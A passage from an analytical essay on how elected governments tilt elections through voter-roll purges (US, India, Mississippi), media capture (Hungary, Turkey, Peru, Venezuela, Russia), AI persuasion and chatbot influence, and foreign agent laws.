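States choose whether to use SAVE. The Justice Department tried to bypass that choice by demanding the states' unredacted rolls, including Social Security and driving licence numbers, so it could run the checks itself. It sued 30 states that refused (Sneed 2026, *Appeals court deals biggest setback yet to Trump DOJ’s demands*). The department relied on a 1960 civil rights law, which Congress passed to expose officials who kept Black citizens from voting. In June a federal appeals court held that the law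 did not cover Michigan's roll. Nine trial judges had already ruled against the department.

In October another judge struck down the whole policy of reviewing state rolls. Rivas (2026), in *Federal judge shuts down Trump DOJ’s nationwide voter roll crusade*, writes that the ruling also barred the department from using, for this programme, rolls that states had handed over willingly. (Rivas writes for Democracy Docket, a site founded by a Democratic election lawyer.)

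California had refused to give up its confidential voter roll, so Homeland Security compared the public copy with government records and data from LexisNexis, a commercial research service, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Trump loses appeals over California ballots, Homeland Security operations* (2026). In October the Justice Department sent California a list of about 20,000 likely noncitizens and demanded that officials set their ballots aside uncounted. The department called this a modest request that would still allow legal votes to be counted later.

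The list had many errors. KJZZ's *The Supreme Court rejects a DOJ push to separate California ballots* (2026) reports that data scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles could not find 42 per cent of its names on the current roll, and that they found naturalised citizens among the rest. Business Standard's *US Supreme Court rejects Trump admin's push to set aside California ballots* reports that when a judge asked a Justice Department lawyer whether the error rate was high, he called that ["a fair statement"] and said this was why the department wanted local officials to help check the list. A trial judge and an appeals court refused the department's request to separate the ballots, and the Supreme Court also refused it on the night before the election.

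Noncitizens sometimes vote. The department has charged more than 200 people with voting as noncitizens in past elections, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects Trump's effort to force California to separate mail ballots* (2026). But California alone has 23 million registered voters, and when noncitizen voting is this rare, even a small error rate makes most flags wrong.

### India's Special Intensive Revision

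India's Election Commission has carried out a far larger exercise. Its Special Intensive Revision, which began in Bihar in June 2025, required every voter to submit a new form. Those who were not on the state's 2003 roll also needed documents to prove they were eligible. The Commission argued that it had a constitutional duty to keep noncitizens off the roll, and that two decades of migration and unreported deaths had made the existing roll unreliable.

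Bihar's draft roll omitted 6.5 million of 78.9 million names. The Commission said 2.2 million of these people had died, 3.6 million had moved or could not be found, and 0.7 million were registered more than once. It published the names, with a reason for each, only after the Supreme Court ordered it to. The Court later made it accept Aadhaar, the national identity number, as proof of identity. After additions and further deletions, the final roll had 74.2 million names.

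West Bengal followed, with 76.6 million voters. Its draft roll, published in December 2025, dropped 5.8 million of them. The Commission then used software to look for "logical discrepancies" between voters' forms and the state's 2002 roll. The Straits Times (2026) calls it an AI-based algorithm, but the triggers it lists are simple rules:

- a name spelled differently in 2002 and 2025
- more than six voters claiming the same ancestor
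- a parent less than 15 or more than 45 years older than the voter
- a grandparent less than 40 years older than the voter
- a gender that did not fit the name

Some of these describe real families, since a couple can have seven children and a man can become a father at 50. Others resulted from poor data. The Reporters' Collective, a group of investigative journalists, found that the Commission had digitised paper rolls, mostly in Bangla, and had computers translate them into English before comparing them. The same surname can come out as Mondal or Mandal, so the software missed matches between voters and their parents.

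By The Reporters' Collective's count, the software flagged 13.1 million people, 17 per cent of the electorate. In Madhya Pradesh it flagged 41 per cent. The Commission had told the Supreme Court that local officers issued the notices, but the journalists found that the software generated them centrally and that officers had to sign tens of thousands within two weeks.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court gave the six million unresolved cases to judicial officers. Hindustan Times' *In 7k WB booths, all cleared voters face EC exclusion plea* reports that 700 officers finished them in six weeks, which is more than 8,500 cases each, or over 200 per working day. They approved 3.2 million people and rejected 2.7 million. Those rejected could appeal to special tribunals, but the tribunals started late, and 2.71 million people could not vote in April's state election. The Court accepted this, telling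 one group of petitioners that they might not be able to vote this time, but that it would protect their ["more valuable right to remain on the rolls"], as quoted in Scroll's *Bengal SIR*.

Appeal results so far suggest that many of those people were eligible. Chatterjee, in *West Bengal SIR*, reports that by 7 August the tribunals had decided only about 2 per cent of the appeals and restored the voter in 91 per cent of those. Saxena (2026), in *West Bengal SIR*, reports that by late November they had decided just over 100,000, and that a petitioner's lawyer put the success rate at 93 per cent. The early cases may not be typical, since people with strong documents could ask for an urgent hearing. But excluded voters have filed 2.2 million appeals, and if only half succeed, the revision will have wrongly kept more than a million people from voting. At the pace so far, hearing them all would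 take over ten years. On 23 November the Supreme Court ordered the Commission to add tribunals and told the tribunals to hear excluded voters first.

State election officials have filed another 1.6 million appeals, against about half of the people whom the judicial officers cleared. A senior official told Hindustan Times that these appeals were a technicality and did not mean the voters were ineligible, but they have lengthened the queue. Bhattacharya and Mitra report in *‘Can’t appeal, can’t vote’* that more than 25,000 other people are still waiting for a first decision, so they can neither vote nor appeal. One is a schoolteacher whom the state assigned to work at the polls in April. In one of the same constituencies, the winning candidate was off the roll until the Supreme Court ordered his return.

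### The evidence on partisan effect

Wrongful removals affect some groups more than others. In Wisconsin in 2018, the political scientist Gregory Huber and colleagues followed registrants whom the state suspected of having moved. At least 4 per cent were wrongly suspected, since they voted at their old address. This error was twice as common among minority registrants as among white registrants.

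In West Bengal, Muslim-majority Murshidabad had the most rejections of any district, according to NE Herald's figures. Of its 1.1 million cases, 450,000 were rejected, or 41 per cent, slightly below the state average of 45 per cent. But Murshidabad had 18 per cent of the state's cases with about 8 per cent of its population, so the imbalance arose mainly at the flagging stage, before any judicial officer saw a file. Muslims in the state vote heavily against the Bharatiya Janata Party, which governs India, so the flags probably hurt the party's opponents more. This doesn't prove that anyone designed the rules for that purpose, since spelling variations and large families could produce the same pattern.

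An uneven burden can still have little effect on who wins. The political scientists Justin Grimmer and Eitan Hersh argued in 2024 that most disputed election rules change few results, because they stop few people from voting and those people do not all support one party. Suppose a purge stops 1 per cent of those who would have voted, and they favour the opposition by 60 to 40. The opposition's margin falls by about 0.2 percentage points. If the purge stops 4 per cent and they favour the opposition by 80 to 20, the margin falls by about 2.4 points, which would decide many elections. West Bengal's exclusions were close to 4 per cent of the draft roll, but nobody has established how those people would have voted.

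Mississippi's Republican secretary of state added address data from Experian, a credit-reporting company, to the state's usual voter roll checks, and the number of "inactive" voters rose from 171,000 in 2024 to more than 230,000 before the 2026 midterms. The state makes voters inactive on the day it sends them notice, so some learned of the change at the polling station and had to cast provisional ballots. The Democrat, Scott Colom, still won the Senate race by just over 8,000 votes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mississippi saw a spike in ‘inactive’ voters for the midterms* (2026). He might have won by more without the new data, and an increase of about 60,000 inactive voters could have changed the result of a race that close.

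### Better matching and the three tests

AI would help more with records that now need a person to read them, such as faded scans or names in two alphabets, than with simple matching, since SAVE already scans millions of records. It could also write a separate, plausible challenge to each voter. In 2021, Georgia passed a law that let any voter challenge an unlimited number of others. ProPublica found in 2023 that six activists had filed most of the roughly 100,000 challenges that followed. County boards rejected most of them, but had to consider them first. AI would reduce the work of producing such challenges, but the hearings would take as much work as before unless officials automated those too.

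AI's effect on the completeness of the roll depends on who sets the rules. A careful commission could use AI to recognise Mondal and Mandal as one surname, look for other evidence of a family link and write only to voters whose cases remained doubtful. That would cut wrongful removals and find more dead people still on the roll. A partisan commission could test thousands of neutral-looking rules on the roll and adopt those that flagged the most voters in opposition areas. For example, a limit on the number of voters per ancestor most affects communities with large families. Outsiders could detect this if the commission published its rules and the number of voters flagged in each district, but they would need to detect it before the election.

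Default rules would limit the damage from either kind of system. Delaware, Maryland, Oklahoma and Rhode Island generally give voters time to answer a notice before making them inactive, so the same Experian data would have done less harm there than in Mississippi. AI could also speed up appeals. Tribunals in West Bengal could use it to find the cases that rested only on a spelling difference and, if the law let them decide those cases together, restore many people to the rolls in days.

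A successor government can restore deleted names by ordinary administrative means, more easily if it has a copy of the old roll, and AI changes little about this. But voters who missed an election cannot get that vote back, and the government that wins it may also control the next revision of the roll. The combined databases can also outlast the purge, and a government could use them for other purposes, such as finding people it wants to punish.

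## Media capture by elected governments

Most voters stay on the roll even after a purge, so an incumbent also has reason to influence what they know when they vote. Media capture is control of the news by a government or its allies through ownership, licences, regulators or money, without formal censorship. A few critical outlets usually go on publishing, while the channels that reach most people support the government. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government came to control over 80 per cent of the media, according to the Reuters Institute's *Hungary* (2026), which calls this the most advanced system of media capture in the European Union.

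### Friendly buyers

The simplest way to capture an outlet is to have an ally buy it. Owners often sell because their other businesses depend on the state. In 2009 Turkey's tax authorities fined Doğan, the country's largest media group, about $2.5 billion after its newspapers covered a charity fraud case that embarrassed the governing party. The government called the fine a routine tax matter. Doğan sold two newspapers in 2011. In March 2018, three months before presidential and parliamentary elections, it sold the rest of its media, including the daily *Hürriyet* and the news channel CNN Türk, to Demirören, a conglomerate close to President Erdoğan. Ziraat, a state-owned bank, lent much of the roughly $900 million purchase price.

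In Hungary, businessmen close to Orbán spent years buying media outlets separately. In November 2018 they donated more than 400 of them, including every county daily newspaper, to the new Central European Press and Media Foundation (KESMA). The government declared the merger to be of national strategic importance, which exempted it from review by the competition authority.

The Adani group took over the Indian broadcaster NDTV by way of an old loan. In August 2022 it bought a little-known company that had lent money to NDTV's founders more than a decade earlier. The loan gave that company the right to take over the founders' holding company, which owned 29 per cent of NDTV. The founders said nobody had consulted them, but by the end of the year they had sold Adani most of their remaining shares. *Collateral Censorship* (Kronick and Marshall, 2024) describes the buyer, Gautam Adani, as a billionaire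 ally of Narendra Modi and NDTV as one of India's most prominent anti-government channels. Adani said that independent media should criticise a government when it is wrong and also have the courage to say when it is right. Ravish Kumar, the best-known presenter on NDTV's Hindi channel, resigned and moved to YouTube, where he soon had millions of subscribers.

### Licences and regulators

Radio and television stations need a licence, so a government can force a station off the air if its owner will not sell. In 2020 Hungary's Media Council refused to renew the licence of Klubrádió, a Budapest talk station critical of the government. Fidesz's two-thirds majority had chosen the council's members. The council cited minor breaches, such as late reports on how much Hungarian music the station had played. Klubrádió left the air in February 2021 and continued online. The European Commission took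 Hungary to the EU's court, arguing that the refusal was disproportionate and discriminatory.

Rules on who may own a station can serve the same purpose. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) describes the case of Baruch Ivcher, an Israeli-born Peruvian who owned most of the country's second-largest channel. He later said he had refused $19 million to give the government a veto over its news. In 1997 the channel reported on the torture of intelligence agents who had talked to the press. The interior ministry then revoked Ivcher's citizenship. Foreigners could not own a television channel, so a compliant judge handed the channel to minority shareholders who supported the government. Even this government faced a backlash for silencing a channel, with noisy demonstrations in Lima and condemnation from the US House of Representatives.

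### State advertising and public broadcasters

A government can also reward friendly outlets by buying advertising from them. Hungary's government is the country's biggest advertiser, and the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Hungary's media battlefield ahead of the 2026 election* cites research suggesting that up to 90 per cent of state advertising money goes to pro-Fidesz media. That figure alone does not prove an exchange of favours, because those outlets might have the audience the state wants to reach.

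*Media Capture through Favor Exchange* (2021), by the economists Adam Szeidl and Ferenc Szucs, studies moments when a Hungarian outlet's owner or loyalties changed suddenly, before its audience had time to change. In the most dramatic case, Lajos Simicska, who owned much of the pro-Fidesz press, fell out publicly with Prime Minister Viktor Orbán on 6 February 2015. Mérték Media Monitor, a Hungarian research group, found no discernible change in state advertising between the 2014 election and that day. The state then largely stopped advertising in Simicska's outlets, and they began to report more on the government's corruption scandals. Across several such changes, Szeidl and Szucs found large favours in both directions. Connected outlets received more state advertising than market reasons could explain, and they gave corruption scandals less coverage when their allies were in power.

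In Argentina, too, more government advertising was associated with slightly less coverage of corruption. Di Tella and Franceschelli (2011), in *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals*, measured how much front-page space the four main newspapers gave to government corruption between 1998 and 2007. A one-standard-deviation rise in monthly government advertising was associated with 0.23 of a front page less coverage per month, or 18 per cent of a standard deviation. The comparison allows for lasting differences between newspapers and for how newsworthy each scandal was, but it is still a correlation, and governments may have advertised more in newspapers that were already less critical of them.

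An incumbent can control a public broadcaster by appointing its managers. Poland's Law and Justice party did this within weeks of taking office in 2015, through an ordinary law that let a minister appoint and dismiss the managers. Hungary's public broadcaster received about 80 billion forints (€207 million) in the first half of 2025, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation. During the 2022 election campaign, the broadcaster gave the opposition's candidate for prime minister five minutes of airtime.

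### What Montesinos paid

Vladimiro Montesinos ran Peru's intelligence service for Alberto Fujimori, who won the presidency in a free election in 1990. He bribed politicians, judges and media owners, kept their receipts and filmed many of the meetings. McMillan and Zoido used records from 1998 to 2000 to compare how much he paid each group.

| Target | Typical bribe per month | Estimated total per month | Whom he had to buy |
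|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition politicians | $5,000–20,000 | Under $300,000 | Ten more members of Congress for a majority |
| Judges | $5,000–10,000 | About $250,000 | Three of the five Supreme Court judges, and some in lower courts |
| Television owners | $500,000–1.5 million for the three largest channels | Over $3 million | Every widely watched channel |

Montesinos's bribe to a television owner was typically about a hundred times as large as his bribe to a politician. For $500,000 a month, Channel 2 agreed to let him review each day's news before broadcast and not to mention any candidate for Congress or the presidency without his written approval. McMillan and Zoido infer from the size of these bribes that television was the strongest check on the government.

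They give two reasons why television owners could charge more than members of Congress. The first is bargaining power. The opposition had 69 members of Congress and Montesinos needed only ten, so he could pass over anyone who asked for too much. (He bought 17, twelve to change parties and five as informants.) But a single independent channel could expose him however many others he had bought, so each owner could hold out for more. The second reason is that television creates common knowledge. A citizen who learns of a government crime will usually protest only if she expects others to join in, and when everyone has seen the same broadcast, she knows that the others know too.

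McMillan and Zoido write the value to Montesinos of controlling the media and the judges as V(M, J), where each letter is 1 if he controls that check and 0 if he does not. They argue that

V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0, and V(0, 1) = 0

Control of the media was valuable on its own, while control of the courts added value only when combined with control of the media.

The size of the bribes does not prove this last claim, because a price depends on the seller's bargaining power as well as on what the buyer gains. Even if Congress had been as able as television to bring Montesinos down, he would have paid its members less because so many were for sale. Television owners were also richer, so a few thousand dollars would not have tempted them.

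The government's fall is better evidence that television mattered. Montesinos had not bribed Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of viewers. Its owners, who also published the newspaper *El Comercio*, cared about their reputation and may have refused a bribe. In September 2000 the channel repeatedly showed a video of Montesinos paying a congressman to change sides. The bribed channels then broadcast the video too, despite his threats, and Fujimori soon fled the country. But an opposition congressman had obtained and released the tape, so television was not the only cause. Peru is strong evidence that television was the most expensive check on the government to buy, and somewhat weaker evidence that it mattered most.

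### How a lost channel changes votes

Researchers have measured the effect on votes more directly by comparing places that could and could not receive an independent channel. In Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, the only national channel independent of the government reached three quarters of the population, and whether a town could receive it depended partly on accidents of geography and equipment. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) estimates that the channel cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points and raised the main opposition parties' combined vote by 6.3 points.

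RCTV was Venezuela's most popular channel, with well-loved soap operas and news programmes that criticised Hugo Chávez. His government accused it of supporting the failed coup of 2002 and did not renew its licence. When the licence expired on 27 May 2007, more than 60 per cent of the population lost the channel. Households with cable could watch it again within months.

Kronick and Marshall compared precincts where most people had lost RCTV with precincts where most had cable. Support for Chávez had followed parallel trends in the two groups before 2007. Over the next four elections, precincts that had mostly lost the critical channel moved two points further against him than the cable precincts, which implies that losing it reduced his support among the affected voters by three to four points. The effect was concentrated where people had probably watched RCTV most, and in surveys the people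 affected thought worse of Chávez but no worse of the economy. Kronick and Marshall conclude that voters were punishing him for the loss of their programmes.

Closing RCTV could still have helped Chávez through its effect on the remaining channels. In Kronick and Marshall's model, a pro-government channel tries to maximise

γA + E[V]

where A is its share of the audience, E[V] is the vote share it expects the incumbent to win, and γ is how much it cares about audience. Slanted news can raise V, but some viewers will switch to a neutral rival. Once the government closes the rival, slant costs the channel fewer viewers, so it can slant its news further.

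To test this, they gathered about 4,000 hours of newscasts from 2006 to 2009 and used large language models to classify each item's topic and tone. After RCTV closed, its main competitors, Venevisión and Televen, became friendlier to Chávez than the opposition news channel Globovisión. They also spent less time on crime and more on foreign news. Newspapers did not change similarly, which suggests the cause was weaker competition between channels rather than general fear of the government. Voters with cable also saw the friendlier news, so the comparison between precincts cannot measure its effect on votes. Nobody knows whether closing RCTV gained or lost Chávez votes overall.

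*Opposition Media, State Censorship, and Political Accountability* (Knight and Tribin, 2019) compares places that could still receive Globovisión, mainly around Caracas and Valencia, with places that could not. After RCTV closed, Chávez's vote share fell by about seven points where Globovisión was available and about five points elsewhere, so the loss of the last opposition channel gained him roughly two points. In the areas with Globovisión, households without cable watched 153 fewer minutes of RCTV news a week but 78 more minutes of Globovisión news. The difference in votes had shrunk by 2012. Knight and Tribin suggest that viewers without Globovisión gradually learned to take the censorship into account.

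Two points is much less than the 8.9 found in Russia. One likely reason is that the Russian government's party was only a few months old in 1999, while most Venezuelans had held firm opinions about Chávez for years.

### Informational autocracy and Hungary's 2026 election

In *Informational Autocrats* (2019), the economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman call this kind of rule informational autocracy. It rests on persuading people that the leader is competent and popular, with little open violence. In their model, a small informed elite knows how well the leader governs, while the wider public has to judge from its living standards and the news. An incompetent leader pays the elite to keep quiet or censors it, and uses propaganda on everyone else. Open repression would suggest that the leader has something to hide. The strategy becomes expensive when the elite is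 large, and it may fail if living standards drop so far that the leader cannot explain the decline away with propaganda.

The Hungarian election of April 2026 tested this account. Péter Magyar's party Tisza defeated Fidesz by 14 points, although many people had assumed that captured media gave Fidesz an almost insurmountable advantage (Lakmusz, *Experts’ takeaways from the Hungarian election*, 2026). Political Capital's *The Desire for Change Swept Away the Orbán Regime* (2026) finds that Fidesz's information machinery had lost reach and effectiveness, and that it could not override the discontent Magyar had managed to organise over the economy and other failures. It adds that Fidesz's leaders had come to believe their own media, so the defeat surprised them. Social Europe (2026), by contrast, says that the machine lost "while still operating at full capacity". Both descriptions can be true,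 because a broadcaster can produce as much propaganda as ever while its audience shrinks or stops believing it.

Hungary's captured newspapers, radio stations and television channels were losing audiences, like traditional media everywhere, according to Transitions, a magazine on eastern Europe. Political Capital's *Fidesz's political myths have lost their appeal* (2026) reports a poll from a few weeks before the vote, in which 56 per cent of Fidesz supporters believed the claim that foreign governments and international organisations controlled the opposition. But 58 per cent of the whole population rejected it, and only 25 per cent of undecided voters believed it.

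Fidesz had made up for lost audiences by buying social media ads. In October 2025, Meta and Google stopped accepting political ads in the EU because of new transparency rules. Political Capital judges that this substantially reduced Fidesz's advantage. Enforcement was poor. EDMO (2026), a European network that studies disinformation, reports that 457 political ads from Fidesz and two opposition parties still appeared on Meta's platforms in the first six weeks of 2026. Fidesz also tried to organise its supporters to spread its posts. Euronews (2026) reports that two Fidesz-backed Facebook groups ran more than 4,000 ads to recruit members, but got little engagement. Magyar's posts averaged 2,325 shares in February and March, compared with about 1,000 for Orbán's, according to Telex's *Polish analysis finds that Orbán has lost the digital battle against Magyar* (2026).

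Fidesz and its allies also used AI much more than their opponents did. They fabricated scenes of war and of what the opposition would supposedly do in office, some of them violent and highly realistic. Political Capital found that this material reached a wide audience, but mainly reinforced partisans' existing views and may have made some Fidesz voters more sceptical. Among social-media users, 73 per cent had encountered manipulative AI content and 90 per cent considered its political use unacceptable. These figures do not measure votes, so they cannot rule out that the videos won over a few people.

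Although Fidesz lost, the captured media may still have helped it win 39 per cent of the vote after years of stagnant growth and high inflation. In the Russian and Venezuelan studies, control of a channel changed the vote by two to nine points. An advantage of that size would decide many elections, though it was too small to decide this one.

### How persuasive AI is

Conversations with AI persuade people more effectively than one-way messages such as the AI videos in Hungary. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models, which argued for one side. The most persuasive configuration moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. Training a model for persuasion increased its effect by up to 51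 per cent, while tailoring arguments to the individual added little. The models persuaded mainly by supplying many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Roughly 40 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

Hackenburg and colleagues report in a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI persuaded people better than champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Views of candidates may be harder to change than views on issues. Hause Lin and colleagues found in 2025 that conversations with AI moved likely Trump voters about four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, though opposition voters in Canada and Poland moved about ten points.

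All these participants had agreed to take part in a study, whereas a government has to get voters to listen. Suppose a conversation moves people ten points and 40 per cent of the effect lasts until election day. If 5 per cent of voters have such a conversation, the average view moves by 10 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.2 points. If 60 per cent do, it moves by 2.4 points. These are changes in attitude, and fewer people would change their vote. In a real campaign, the other side would also make its case, possibly with the same technology. Some experts quoted in George and Klaus (2026), in *AI and Democracy*, call AI's effect on elections so far "overblown". That was a reasonable verdict on the fake images and recordings of 2024, but we can infer little from it about persuasive conversations, which few campaigns had yet tried on a large scale.

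### Content and distribution

AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce, but this does little for a government like Orbán's, because Fidesz already had ample money and journalists and lacked voters who would believe them. Lower costs matter more to a poorer government, or to a media owner whose staff refuse to cooperate. When the Hungarian news site Index dismissed its editor in 2020, more than 70 journalists resigned, and some of them founded Telex. With AI to write the news, a captured outlet could survive such a walkout more easily.

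AI may help a government more with monitoring coverage than with writing it. Montesinos had staff transcribe the news around the clock to check that owners kept their side of the bargain. The language models that Kronick and Marshall used to classify newscasts could check every local station and podcast in a country, and officials could then adjust each outlet's advertising to match its coverage. This would make media capture easier and more complete, because the government would no longer have a good reason to ignore small outlets, as Montesinos did. But it would not reduce the bargaining power of an owner whose channel could expose the government. AI also lets a few journalists search thousands of public contracts and run a news site cheaply, so the government may have more independent outlets to buy.

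Distribution is harder to control, because audiences can leave. *The Limits of Propaganda* (Knight and Tribin, 2016) found that when Chávez's government interrupted Venezuelan television with compulsory broadcasts, the viewers who switched off were mostly those watching opposition news. AI could run thousands of convincing social-media accounts and reply to each user individually, which would get around a ban on political advertising. But foreign companies own the main platforms and can remove such accounts, and in Hungary using loopholes did not make up for the lost advertising. AI could therefore make media capture more complete only if the platforms cooperated. A later government could end any such gain by no longer paying for the accounts.

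### Chatbots as gatekeepers

A chatbot differs from propaganda in that people choose to consult it. The Digital News Report for 2025, a survey of 48 countries, found that 7 per cent of people, and 15 per cent of those under 25, used AI chatbots for news each week. If most voters come to rely on a few assistants for political information, whoever influences the answers will reach most voters.

Elected governments have already tried to influence AI chatbots. In early 2024, Google's Gemini's answer to a question about whether Modi was a fascist angered Indian ministers. Within days, the government told companies to get permission before releasing unreliable AI models to the public, though it dropped the requirement two weeks later. In July 2025, a Turkish court blocked some answers from Grok, X's chatbot, after it generated insults about Erdoğan.

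Licensing would make capture easier, since a regulator would deal with a handful of companies rather than hundreds of newspapers. But the companies would have some bargaining power. Like Peru's television owners, each could undermine the government's control by refusing to cooperate, and a large foreign company can afford to lose one market. A government that blocked a popular assistant would also risk the anger Chávez faced over RCTV, because people use assistants for homework and office work as well as for news. It would do better to leave the assistant running and demand small changes, such as a refusal to discuss a corruption case or a friendlier summary of the economy. Companies that saw a competitor punished might make such changes without an explicit order.

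This could make capture more complete than it was in Hungary or Peru, because the changes would reach people who never watch state television. But voters could still open a newspaper or a foreign website, and those with the technical skill could run a freely available model on their own computers. Researchers could also ask an assistant the same questions in several countries and publish how its answers differ.

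A new government could repeal the licensing rules with an ordinary majority, unless its predecessor had protected them with a supermajority requirement or a regulator appointed for a long term, as Fidesz did with the Media Council. The companies could then change their chatbots' answers within days. Anyone can read a captured newspaper's old articles in its archive, but a chatbot's past answers are in millions of private conversations, so without the companies' records the new government might never learn how far its predecessor had altered them.

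## Foreign agent laws and limits on civil society

Independent news sites often depend on grants from foreign foundations and governments because few local businesses will risk advertising with them. Many groups that observe elections, investigate corruption or take the state to court also depend on foreign grants. A foreign agent law requires groups with foreign funding to register, file reports or carry a label, and penalizes those that don't. Russia passed the best-known one in 2012. Elected governments in Hungary, Georgia and El Salvador have since adopted similar laws, and India has restricted foreign donations since the 1970s.

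### From trigger to prosecution

Georgia's parliament adopted the Law on Transparency of Foreign Influence in 2024, a year after protests forced the government to withdraw it. The law follows the usual sequence, starting with a broad trigger. Any non-governmental group or media outlet that gets more than 20 per cent of its income from abroad must join a public register, whatever it does with the money. The register labels it an organisation "serving the interests of a foreign power", and the organisation must file a financial declaration every year. Officials can demand an organisation's records. If it refuses to register, they can register it themselves, and it faces a yearly fine of 25,000 lari (about $9,330). Human Rights Watch's *Georgia* (2026) describes a disability rights group that considered registering but stopped when it saw that the justice ministry required its beneficiaries'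 medical data, which the group had no right to disclose.

The officials then choose whom to pursue. In 2013, Russian prosecutors inspected more than 300 groups and found signs of "political activity" at Women of the Don, a human rights organisation in the south. Its head, Valentina Cherevatenko, registered a separate foundation under the same name. Prosecutors treated this as a criminal attempt to evade the law. openDemocracy's *Five years of Russia's foreign agent law* reports that she faced up to two years in prison before the case ended for lack of evidence. Even a failed prosecution can occupy a small organisation for months and frighten its donors.

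### The American model

Governments usually cite the US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) as the precedent for their foreign agent laws. *The Impact of Russia’s “Foreign Agents” Legislation on Civil Society* recounts that the legislators who proposed the Russian law cited it. Georgia's government describes its second such law, passed in 2025, as the equivalent of FARA.

FARA covers people who do certain kinds of work for a foreign principal, such as lobbying officials or running a publicity campaign, at its request or under its direction or control. A clinic that accepts a Swedish grant and decides for itself how to treat its patients is not an agent. The Russian law of 2012 required only that a group receive foreign money and engage in political activity, so officials did not have to show that the donor had given any instructions. Ordinary lobbying disclosure covers people paid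 to influence officials, whether the client is foreign or domestic.

FARA is loosely worded, and prosecutors' restraint has done much to keep it from becoming a tool of repression. The Justice Department's inspector general counted only seven criminal cases under it between 1966 and 2015. Georgia's 2025 law, like FARA, requires direction, request or control by a foreign principal and carries a maximum sentence of five years. But the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner, Michael O'Flaherty, told the European Court of Human Rights that the Georgian law's definition of political activity covers "virtually any activity aimed at shaping domestic or foreign policy", as quoted in The Messenger's *Council of Europe Rights Commissioner Challenges Georgia's Foreign Agents Law* (2026). A government with compliant prosecutors and judges can therefore copy much of FARA's text without the restraint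 that has limited its use in the United States.

### How the Russian law grew

Vladimir Putin's government introduced Russia's 2012 foreign agent law after mass protests against his return to the presidency, according to CIVICUS's *Cutting civil society’s lifeline*. Almost no group registered voluntarily, and parliament has repeatedly widened the law since.

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Foreign-funded groups engaged in "political activity" must register |
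| 2014 | The justice ministry can list a group without its consent |
| 2017 | The label extends to media outlets |
| 2019–20 | The label extends to individuals |
| 2022 | "Foreign influence" is enough, without any foreign money |
| 2024 | Listed people can no longer stand for election |

Russia's foreign agent register had listed about 150 organisations by late 2016. Amnesty International (2016) found that they included environmental groups, HIV-prevention projects and a photography club. By June 2026 the total had reached 1,211 people and organisations. Kommersant's *Влияние без вливания* (2026) reports that the justice ministry had removed 249 of these, but only 16 were individuals, and most of the rest were organisations that had shut down.

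Russia's deputy justice minister, Oleg Sviridenko, told senators that only 4 per cent of the 219 names added to the foreign agent register in 2025, or about nine, had received foreign funding. He used this to defend the 2022 change, because the ministry could not have listed the others under the old rule. He said foreign influence mostly came as "organisational and methodological help" or in "other forms". For many of those listed, the help was a platform for their views. All 109 people who challenged their listing in court lost.

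Russia was no longer a competitive regime by then, so its law shows what foreign agent laws can become more than how an elected majority starts to use them. A government can also use such a law to help decide who competes in elections. In July 2026, about ten weeks before a parliamentary election, the Russian justice ministry listed as foreign agents Boris Nadezhdin, who had tried to run against Putin in 2024 on an anti-war platform, and the group Candidates' Headquarters. The ministry's stated reasons, in *О реестре иностранных агентов* (2026), included spreading unreliable information about the electoral system.

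### Labels, taxes and permission

Hungary's 2017 law was much milder. It required groups receiving more than about €23,000 a year from abroad to disclose their donors and call themselves "foreign-funded". The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against it in 2020, and Hungary's parliament repealed it the next year.

In December 2023 Fidesz tried another approach by creating the Sovereignty Protection Office. The Office could not punish anyone, but it could investigate parties, churches, media outlets and private citizens and publish its conclusions. It accused the Hungarian branch of Transparency International of "harmful activities", according to Swissinfo's *Hungría cierra entidad creada por Orbán para investigar a opositores y críticos*. The European Commission took Hungary to court again in October 2024. EUobserver reports that the Commission did not ask the judges to suspend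 the law in the meantime, so the Office was still working when Hungary voted in April 2026. An adviser to the court had concluded in February that the law breached EU rights, but the judges had not ruled by the time the new parliament voted to abolish the Office on 30 June.

Fidesz also drafted a bill in 2025 that would have let the government blacklist groups and cut off their foreign money, but shelved it. The bill unintentionally led more Hungarians than ever to assign 1 per cent of their income tax to independent media, according to Telex's *Law establishing Sovereignty Protection Office violates EU law* (2026).

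Georgia went beyond labelling foreign-funded organisations in April 2025, when it began requiring foreign donors to get government approval for each grant. In March 2026 parliament extended the rule to expert advice and technical help, with prison terms of up to six years (JAMnews, *Expert assesses Georgian Dream's 2024–26 laws targeting civil society*). When the ruling party announced the 2026 package, it also proposed barring people who work for substantially foreign-funded organisations from political parties for eight years (Ekho Kavkaza, *«Грузинская мечта» криминализирует иностранное финансирование*). That would prevent opposition parties from recruiting many of the people best qualified to help them.

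El Salvador's foreign agent law of May 2025 added a 30 per cent tax on the foreign money that registered agents receive, unless the registry exempts them. Fines can reach $250,000. Cristosal, the country's best-known human rights organisation, moved its operations abroad two months after the law passed, though the arrest of its leading anti-corruption lawyer that May had also given it reason to leave.

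India has the oldest system of the four. Indira Gandhi's government passed the first Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act in 1976, and a coalition led by her party replaced it in 2010, so Narendra Modi inherited a strict law. A group needs the home ministry's permission to accept foreign money and must usually renew its registration every five years. In 2020 Modi's government banned groups from passing foreign donations to one another, which cut off small charities that relied on larger ones. It also lowered the share of foreign donations that groups could spend on administration from 50 to 20 per cent. Indian governments have cancelled more than 20,000 registrations.

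### The case for transparency

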